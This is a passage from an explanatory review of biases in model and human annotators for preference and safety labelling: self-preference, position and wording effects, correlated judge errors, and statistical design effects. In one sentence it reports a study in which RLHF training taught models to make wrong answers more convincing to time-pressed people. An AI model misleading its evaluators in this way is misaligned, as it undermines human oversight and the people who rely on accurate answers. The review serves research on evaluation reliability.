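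Some studies find much less self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that models often misjudge questions they can't answer, regardless of which model wrote the candidate answers. They took cases where a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 28% chance of winning against a correct answer and other models' wrong answers 30%, which shows poor judgment but not self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62% and other models' 43%, a self-preference of 19 percentage points.

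Over 37,448 comparisons, mostly with older models, only 10.4% of what earlier methods would have counted as self-preference exceeded this control, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The effect is larger than that percentage suggests, because the starting figure includes every vote for a judge's own bad answer, including those it would cast by guessing. Judges typically gave such answers about a 40% chance, and a tenth of that is 4 percentage points, close to the lower end of what Awuni and colleagues found.

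Ansari and colleagues report larger results on the same scale. Rising one position in a list of eight means beating one more of seven rivals, so a rise of 1.22 positions equals winning 17 percentage points more often. In simulated conversations between doctors and patients, the figure fell to between 8 and 9 points. Their results could be larger because their models are newer, because the answers are long, or because each model judged its own writing as well as its family's. In contrast, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, report only minor family preferences among three older open models that compared feedback on stories.

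In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having models judge selections instead of written text. Without information about who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and strictness. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Model names had no such effect in the medical study, possibly because models can't always identify their own names. Developers can avoid this bias by leaving out the labels, but they can't easily hide a familiar writing style.

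### When the annotator is related to the model in training

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. Li and colleagues (2025) named this problem *Preference Leakage*. They trained small "student" models on answers from different large models, then had the large models judge the students against each other. Each judge tended to favour the student trained on its own answers. Li and colleagues describe three ways the judge can be related to the source of the training data: the two are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

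These relationships are common in the datasets described earlier. GPT-4 labelled the pairs in TaP, including those with its own answers, and DeepSeek's model grades its own answers during training. Self-preference distorts labels most in a dataset like TaP's, where the annotator's own answers are compared with other models'. If both answers in a pair come from one model, as with Nvidia's judge, a preference for that model applies to both and largely cancels out. The annotator can still favour whichever answer reads more like its own writing, and training on such labels can strengthen that style.

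### The same weaknesses in people

Human labels are subject to these biases too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had a model write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback could make wrong answers more convincing, so that people with limited time approved more of them.

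People can also be careless. The third rater Soumik recruited for the markdown comparison chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. The order was random, so the votes split 14 for markdown and 16 for prose, and Soumik discarded them. A developer who collects one label per pair from a large crowd might never notice such a rater.

It is unclear whether a confident tone sways people or models more, because the evidence comes from separate experiments that used different answers and tasks. The 5.9% of correct choices that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed therefore can't be compared with the errors that crowd workers missed.

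## How much does the way the question is put change the label?

An annotator can judge the same two answers twice and give different labels because the form of the question changed. Survey researchers distinguish two causes. A wording effect occurs when a change of words changes people's answers, as when they are asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements instead of whether it should "allow" them. A mode effect comes from how people receive the question and record their answers, even when the words are identical. For labels, the mode includes the screen layout and the number of items shown at once. Asking annotators to score each answer instead of choosing between them changes both the mode and the question.

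### Separating the annotator from the form

Replacing a person with a model also changes how the question is presented. For example, a person sees bold type on a web page where the model's prompt usually has asterisks. If the model chooses the longer answer more often than people do, the cause could be the change of annotator, the change in presentation, or both.

A crossed design could separate them. Some people would see the usual page and others the model's plain-text prompt, while the model would label the same pairs from the prompt and from the people's page and guidelines. With invented numbers, the shares of pairs in which the longer answer wins might be:

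| | Web page | Plain-text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 60% |
| Model | 62% | 70% |

The usual comparison, between people who see the annotation page and a model that sees the prompt, shows a gap of 15 percentage points. If we change the form of the question first and then the annotator, the form accounts for 5 points and the annotator for 10. If we change the annotator first, the annotator accounts for 7 points and the form for 8. The splits differ because switching from the page to the prompt shifts the model's labels more than people's, so even an experiment that tests both annotators on both forms may not give a single figure for the mode effect.

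### Five screens for the same tweets

There is good experimental evidence that screen design affects the labels human annotators give. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to one of five screen designs. All the workers saw the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and nearly all of the same 3,000 tweets received three labels under each design.

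| Screen design | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. People ticked whichever labels applied, so they could skip a box without deciding whether it did, which is harder when each question has its own screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this design is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. When people went through all their tweets twice, they applied each label less often on the second pass, possibly because they were tired.

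The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each screen, using BERT, an older language model. They tested the classifiers on other tweets with labels from all five screens. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77.2% after training on the single-screen labels and 79.2% to 80.2% after training on the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. The differences were modest, and the classifiers didn't do better on labels from their own screen than on labels from the others. But a developer who used only one screen couldn't notice these differences.

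### The same tweets, labelled by models

The closest study to the crossed design is *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), which gave these 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. The study kept the definitions fixed and varied whether the model answered both questions together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

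Asking both questions together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' rate by 2.7 points when the question about offensive language came first. In the study's regression, models called about 79% of tweets offensive when asked the questions separately, one tweet at a time, while people averaged 58% on the split screens. With the questions together, the rates were about 82% for models and 52% for people. Asking the questions together therefore widened the gap from roughly 22 points to 30, although most of the gap was there either way.

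People ticked boxes on one screen, while the models wrote two labels in a fixed order. Neither group was given the other's version of the task, so part of the remaining 22 points could still come from the difference in format.

Showing the models six tweets at a time also lowered the rate of offensive labels by 5.9 points, and asking for their confidence raised it by 2.3. The effects varied by model. Showing six tweets raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four, so a correction designed for one model could make another's labels worse.

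The models' labels agreed less between different prompt designs (median kappa 0.76) than between repeated runs of the same prompt (0.91), so repeating a prompt reveals little of the effect of its design. Across designs that didn't ask for confidence, the rate at which models labeled tweets as offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the rate for hate speech 5.1. Across the different screens shown to people, the figures were 3.3 and 2.7. Models may be more sensitive to form than people, but half of these prompt designs showed six tweets at a time, and this wasn't tried with people.

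### The order of the answers

The simplest way to change the form of a preference question is to swap the two answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this for 1,200 pairs with four judges that had to pick a winner. The judges reversed their verdicts, picking the same position both times, in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. Longer texts can make this worse. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed 78.7% of its verdicts on one benchmark.

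The direction of a judge's reversals shows whether it leans towards a position or has no stable preference. A reversal rate near 50% can't distinguish the two, because a judge that flipped a coin would also reverse itself half the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. It picked the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 such cases, 68 favouring the second position and 38 the first.

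Other studies report only the net lean, which is how far the share of wins for the first position is from 50%. Among 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), it ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Every pair with a consistent winner gives each position one win, so without ties

$$P(\text{first wins}) - 0.5 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares of pairs in which the judge picks the first or the second position both times. Qwen must therefore have reversed itself on at least 38% of pairs. Gemini's figure shows that it has almost no lean, but it could still have reversed itself often, as long as the reversals went equally in both directions.

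Letting the judge declare a tie can hide how much its verdicts depend on the order of the responses. Suppose a judge reverses its verdict on 40 of 100 pairs when the order is swapped. With the option to answer "equal", it reverses only 10, but in another 25 pairs it declares a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other. Its verdict still depends on the order in 35 pairs.

### What averaging both orders fixes

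Developers often run both orders and average the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did for their summaries. The Bradley-Terry model shows what this does. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, the model can include a term for the display order:

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + \gamma)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the judge's bias towards the answer shown first. Suppose answer A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, so an unbiased judge would choose A 62% of the time. With $\gamma = 3$, the judge chooses A 97% of the time when A comes first and 8% when it comes second. The average is 52%, which still favours A but much more weakly. Averaging the log-odds (3.5 and −2.5) instead gives 0.5, which recovers the 62%, provided the bias is the same for every pair.

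Averaging over both answer orders also leaves other biases in place. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight preference benchmarks. Averaging raised mean agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%, with gains on seven of the eight. On LLMBar, which is designed so that the worse answer looks better, agreement fell from 48.3% to 45.6%. Position bias had made some of the judges' verdicts arbitrary, which kept agreement near 50%. Without it, their preference for longer answers had more effect.

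### Choosing an answer or scoring each one

When a model compares two answers directly, an irrelevant difference between them can decide the result. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which answer each of four open models preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the four models again. The preference changed in about 35% of cases when the models compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

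The direct comparisons already combined both orders of the answers, so order can't explain the difference. In a second experiment, the judges only had to decide whether answers followed formatting rules. They still favoured answers with the irrelevant features, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length and order. When both answers followed all the rules, scoring them separately produced a tie 85% to 93% of the time, while comparing them directly produced one only 2% to 7% of the time.

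In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored two sets of answers, and the average scores didn't differ significantly. The models still picked winners when they compared the answers directly, and the winners often changed. A preference label from a forced choice can therefore record a difference that the same model's scores would not show.

Scoring each answer separately misses small real differences, and a tie gives the reward model no winner to learn from. TaP therefore switched to showing both answers at once.

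*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both scores and direct choices from people and from GPT-3.5. This allows a comparison of how one part of the question format affects each kind of annotator, although people and the model still received the questions in different ways. The table shows how often scores and direct choices agreed on the same pair of responses.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
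|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Given how often each method produced ties and winners, chance would give the same result in 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, so the kappas are only about 0.11 and 0.06. Some of the disagreement among people isn't caused by the form, because one person's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time. GPT-3.5's ties also differ in meaning from people's, because people chose "equal" themselves, whereas the researchers recorded a tie for the model whenever its choice changed with the order.

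The labelling method also affected reward models trained on the labels. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a chat model. When people compared the picked answers directly with a reference model's, the reward model trained on choices raised the chat model's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points with the reward model trained on choices and 5.0 with the one trained on scores. A developer who both trains and tests with choices may therefore overestimate the improvement.

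Direct comparison may help human annotators more than it helps a single model. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judging aesthetic quality agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. They used the scale very differently, with the share of scores at either extreme ranging from 10% to 81% across annotators. Comparing pairs avoids these differences, which don't arise in a dataset with only one model annotator.

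### Rubrics and instructions

Even when a judge scores each answer separately, the score still depends on how the rubric presents the options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that matching an answer to one of five descriptions is a multiple-choice task. On four datasets, all six judges it tested favoured options in certain positions on the list. When a prompt contained several criteria, their order also mattered. The paper proposes rotating the options so that each score appears equally often in each position, then combining the results.

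*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes further tests that leave the quality standard unchanged, such as listing the scores from 5 down to 1, replacing numbers with letter grades, and giving the judge a reference answer with a score attached. The review *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that all three kinds of change distort scores. It also reports that detailed rubrics help on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding tasks when they introduce irrelevant criteria.

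Rewording an instruction can change the labels substantially even when the meaning stays the same. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of one prompt shifted the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other versions. Turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5 points from the original, while replacing words with synonyms made no clear difference. These figures all come from variants of one prompt, so they don't establish how common such large effects are.

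*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) tested language models with checks that survey researchers use to catch careless respondents. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 classified 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Li then shuffled the options or asked which contributions were *not* the main one. Between 5% and 25% of labels changed, and the larger models' labels changed less often.

Following the instructions too closely can also cause errors. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and models decided whether uses of "they" were singular or plural. Kimi K3 was more accurate than the people as a group, though no model beat the best participant. Some of the people's apparent mistakes came from an inconsistency in the annotation scheme, while the models applied the scheme exactly as written. If a preference rubric is flawed, a model may likewise repeat the flaw in every label, whereas disagreement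 among people would give the developer a reason to check the rubric.

### Examples and written reasoning

Some developers include worked examples in the prompt, and the mix of verdicts in those examples can influence the judge. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used prompts with four examples each to have Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The model judged the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout, so any change in acceptance had to come from the prompt.

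| Verdicts in the examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most of the examples in the prompt were accepted ones, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. On NExT-QA, this prompt led to 66 wrong acceptances and seven wrong rejections. An equal skew towards rejected examples didn't lower the acceptance rate.

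Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so the accepting examples reinforced that lean and the rejecting ones only offset it. But in their own results, the judge accepted about as many answers as people did when the examples were balanced, which gives this explanation little support. They also used only one set of examples for each skew, and the accepting set had a different mix of question types. The asymmetry may not hold for other examples or larger judges.

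The experiment used yes-or-no verdicts, but the same risk could apply to preference pairs, for example in Skywork's process, where the prompt includes pairs that people have labelled. If the first answer wins in most of those examples, judging each new pair in both orders would largely cancel the resulting bias toward first answers. It wouldn't cancel a bias toward longer answers, which could arise if the longer answer wins in most of the examples.

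There is less evidence about asking for written reasoning before the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it to reduce judges' position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, reasoning models and the most advanced models had less position bias than small, cheap ones, but these models differ in many other ways. A fair test would give the same model the same pairs with and without written reasoning. In Amin and colleagues' study, reasoning could make models worse at estimating a group's view.

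### Which effects cancel

Swapping the order of the answers reverses an effect that depends on their position, but not one that depends on the answers themselves. Averaging over several prompts reduces only the effects that differ between those prompts.

| Source of the effect | Running both orders | Averaging over reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A lean towards the first or second position | Cancels, though the preference may look weaker | Remains if the order is fixed |
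| A preference for longer or more confident answers | Remains | Remains if every wording allows it |
| One unusual wording | Remains | Shrinks |
| A flawed criterion that appears in every wording | Remains | Remains |
| Examples in which the longer answer usually wins | Remains | Shrinks only if the examples vary too |
| Forcing a choice instead of asking for scores | Remains | Remains |

### When the setup changes a study's conclusion

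Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the human labels and on each set of model labels. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if only the model labels or only the human labels showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

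The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. The measure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, and random conclusions would be wrong about 63% of the time. Many errors occurred when the p-value was near the usual 0.05 threshold, where the error rate approached 70% because a few changed labels could move a result from one side to the other. However, the researchers had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which should have made the tasks easier for the models.

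A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Of the real differences, 98.1% disappeared under at least one combination, and 68.3% reversed under at least one. These figures describe what a search across combinations can find, so they don't show how a typical setup performs. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce a false positive 99% of the time.

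Careful prompting did little to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in that risk, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's accuracy. This suggests that no style of prompt was reliably safer across studies, though prompts may still affect labels.

A developer comparing two chat models can try several judges and prompts, which makes it easier to find a setup in which the new model wins. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

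## Why do more model labels not average the error out?

In a face-to-face survey, answers collected by the same interviewer tend to resemble each other more than answers collected by different interviewers. Survey researchers call this an interviewer effect. For example, an interviewer who seems impatient may get short answers all day. Using a single model annotator affects labels in the same way as having one interviewer conduct an entire survey.

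### What one annotator's labels are worth

The key quantity is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. Schnell and Kreuter, in *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, quote the standard formula from a 1965 textbook by the statistician Leslie Kish. If each interviewer collects $m$ answers, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

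$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

In face-to-face surveys, ρ has ranged from about 0.005 to 0.1. The formula multiplies ρ by the number of answers per interviewer, so even these small values can matter.

Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer in 50% of pairs on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance between annotators is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the variance of a single two-way label is 0.25, so ρ, the correlation between two labels from the same annotator, is 0.01. How precisely 100,000 labels estimate the average rate then depends on how many annotators made them.

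| Annotators | Labels each | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 100 | 2 | 50,000 |
| 10 people | 10,000 | 101 | 990 |
| 1 model | 100,000 | 1,001 | 100 |

Another 900,000 labels from the same model would leave the last figure at about 100, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

The ρ in the last row comes from a group of annotators, because ρ can't be estimated from only one. A single model's departure from the average annotator is a fixed bias, which can't be distinguished from a real difference in quality using that model's labels alone. Ordinary software treats the labels as independent and so reports a very small standard error. *The anchoring method*, a paper on interviewer effects, warns about the same mistake in surveys.

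Using a thousand people averages out only the differences between them, not a lean that most of them share.

### Asking the same model again

Several votes on the same pair follow the same arithmetic. If the errors of $K$ votes have an average correlation of ρ, the votes are worth

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K - 1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts from the same model, with enough randomness for them to vary. On LLMBar, the benchmark where the worse answer looks better, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five votes are therefore worth about 1.0 independent votes from Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 from MiniMax.

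The correlation also predicted the accuracy of majority voting. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation reduced the median error to 0.8 points.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several models reduces error only if they mislabel different pairs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

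Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options attract everyone, including people. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, which is zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

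Models also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model got 41%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores, even after adjustment for accuracy.

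A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so two judges that both get a pair wrong always agree. The important measure for preference labels is how often they get the same pairs wrong.

### What a panel is worth

If the errors of nine judges correlate at 0.6, the panel is equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent judges. Two studies measured such panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with frontier ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. In the table, MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, RewardBench contains preference pairs with a known better answer, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains preference pairs about safety.

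| Panel | Data | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Nine models (Kohli) | RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain) | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five small models (Hossain) | RewardBench | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
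| Six frontier and five small models (Hossain) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On MNLI, all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, so a developer who kept only unanimous labels would keep all of those wrong labels. The panel was barely better than its best member on MNLI (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on RewardBench (92.7% against 95.5%). However, a developer would need correct answers to know which judge was best.

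Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The highest correlation in Kohli's panel was between Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Having the models reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the model panel. This comparison favours people because the correct answer was whatever the majority of 100 human annotators chose. The majority is therefore right by definition, while models that share an unusual reading of a sentence can all be marked wrong. But the models' errors were also strongly correlated on RewardBench, where this objection doesn't apply because the correct answers don't come from a vote.

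Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the frontier models' high correlation. Suppose three judges are each right 96% of the time and err independently, but 4% of the labels in the answer key are wrong. The judges would appear to be 92% accurate, as the three frontier models did on RewardBench. Their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46, because all three would usually disagree with the wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on the small models, which were already wrong on more than a third of pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the three frontier judges disagreed with the dataset's labels on 29% of pairs. They may share a standard that differs from the dataset's, and the correlation can't show which standard is better.

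Adding small, weaker models to the panel of frontier judges raised its effective number of independent judges, because the two groups had few errors in common, but it did not always make the panel more accurate. On RewardBench, the mixed panel was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The effective number measures how much the judges' votes repeat each other, so it can rise even when the added judges are less accurate.

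Counting correlated votes separately also exaggerates statistical significance. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges (five small models with two prompts each) compare better and worse responses in samples of 100 pairs. In one RewardBench category, treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant difference in 79% of samples, while treating each pair as one observation gave a significant difference in 52%. The better responses really were better, so the significant results were correct, but the first method overstated the evidence for them. In two other categories, the choice of method changed the result at most 2% of the time.

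### Why the margin of error becomes more misleading

Messing applies this reasoning to the whole process of labelling with a model, under the name "total evaluation error". The safety experiment described earlier combined its 141 responses and three judges with five wordings of the instructions and three temperature settings. With eight repeats of each combination, it took 50,760 calls to the models. A statistical model then separated the variation due to responses, judges, wordings and their combinations. For $N$ responses, $M$ judges and $V$ wordings, the main terms in the variance of the average rating are

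$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response} \times \text{judge}}}{NM} + \dots$$

Adding responses shrinks only the terms divided by $N$. It doesn't reduce the second term, which reflects how strict or lenient each judge is overall.

This explains why two versions of the paper attribute about 44% of the variance to different sources. The earlier version breaks down the variance of single ratings. Judges' disagreements about particular responses account for 44% of that variance, and wording accounts for less than 5%. The later version breaks down the variance of the average rating across the 141 responses. Averaging partly cancels the disagreements about particular responses, so the 44% in this version comes from differences in how strict the judges are overall. Wording alone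 accounts for less than 0.5%.

An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for variation between the labelled items. The table again uses annotators whose rates of choosing the longer answer average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer picks one annotator at random and uses its labels to estimate the average rate.

| Pairs labelled | Reported margin of error | Actual margin of error | Chance that the reported interval contains 50% |
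|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13.9 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 10.3 points | 45% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 9.8 points | 15% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 9.8 points | 5% |

More pairs improve the estimate slightly, but the reported margin of error shrinks much faster than the actual margin. The interval narrows around the chosen annotator's own rate, as it did in Messing's test on Chatbot Arena. In that test, intervals that accounted for the variation between judges and wordings kept their 95% coverage.

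The breakdown also shows where extra runs help. In the safety experiment, using three judges and three wordings took nine runs and cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single run. Using all five wordings with three judges and eight repeats took 120 runs and reduced the error by only another 5%.

Messing also compared groups of judges on 24 of the safety items. Disagreement about particular items accounted for 61% of the variance among three closed frontier models, 24% in the original group and 28% among three open-weight models. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models share more errors, but the sample is small, and safety judgments on borderline cases may depend more on each developer's standards than on ability. Models can also disagree about borderline cases and still make the same mistakes elsewhere.

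### A bias that every judge shares

A judge's lean can be divided into a part that all the judges share, $b$, and a part of its own. Averaging $K$ judges leaves

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{K}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the judges' own leans, assuming these are independent and each judge labels enough pairs for random noise to be negligible. Comparing judges reveals $\sigma_d$ but says nothing about $b$.

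Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 55% of pairs, and three judges prefer it in 63%, 65% and 67%. The judges' average is 65%, with a standard error of 1.2 points based on the spread between them. With thirty judges and the same average and spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 points, but the estimate would still be 10 points too high. Messing's method also can't detect a bias that all the judges share, so finding one requires an outside standard, such as human labels.

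Averaging labels across judges reduces the biases particular to each model, but not those the models share, such as the preference for markdown. On Chatbot Arena, using Messing's breakdown to decide how to allocate the model calls raised agreement with human voters by 5.5 percentage points.

Whether a shared bias matters depends on how a developer uses the labels. If all the judges are too strict with every chat model by the same amount, the safety scores are too low but the ranking of the models stays the same. A shared preference for length changes the ranking, because it favours whichever model writes longer answers. In preference pairs, it favours the longer answer, and the reward model learns that preference however many judges vote.

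## Are safety labels affected differently?

Uniform strictness can leave a ranking of chat models intact, but it still matters to developers who use safety labels to decide whether a particular answer is harmful or to estimate how common harm is. Harmful cases are usually rare, and missing one can do far more damage than a false alarm. Annotators often apply a written policy rather than their own taste. Model annotators have also been trained to avoid harmful content, which may affect how they judge it.

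### When few items are unsafe

Suppose 500 of 10,000 items, or 5%, are unsafe. An annotator that catches 90% of the unsafe items and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones makes 450 correct flags and 475 false ones. It therefore flags 9.25% of the items, nearly twice the share that are unsafe, and fewer than half of its flags are correct. The table compares this annotator with one that catches 70% of the unsafe items and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, and with one that labels everything safe.

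| | Flags readily | Flags sparingly | Calls everything safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items missed | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| Safe items flagged | 475 | 95 | 0 |
| Reported share unsafe | 9.25% | 4.45% | 0% |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 79% | – |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 94.8% | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 975 | 1,595 | 5,000 |

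An annotator that calls everything safe gets slightly higher agreement than one that finds nine tenths of the harm. Its kappa is zero, however, because the agreement expected by chance is also 95%. But kappa doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is. It is higher for the annotator that flags sparingly, while a developer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would do better with the one that flags readily. At that ratio, the annotator should flag any item with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being unsafe. Labels made this way can work well as a filter but still greatly overstate how common harm is.

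Testing on a balanced dataset can hide the false alarms. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French messages, 4% of the training messages and 50% of the test messages are toxic. If half the items in the example were unsafe, 95% of the first annotator's flags would be right instead of 49%, with no change in its skill.

### Which way do the errors lean?

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) audited three open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion parameters. The models labelled tweets for six tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and opinions on abortion, under four prompts. The table shows the results for the two harmful labels with the plainest prompt. "Missed" is the share of harmful tweets that the model labelled harmless, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless tweets that it labelled harmful.

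| Model | Hate speech: missed | Hate speech: false alarms | Offensive: missed | Offensive: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

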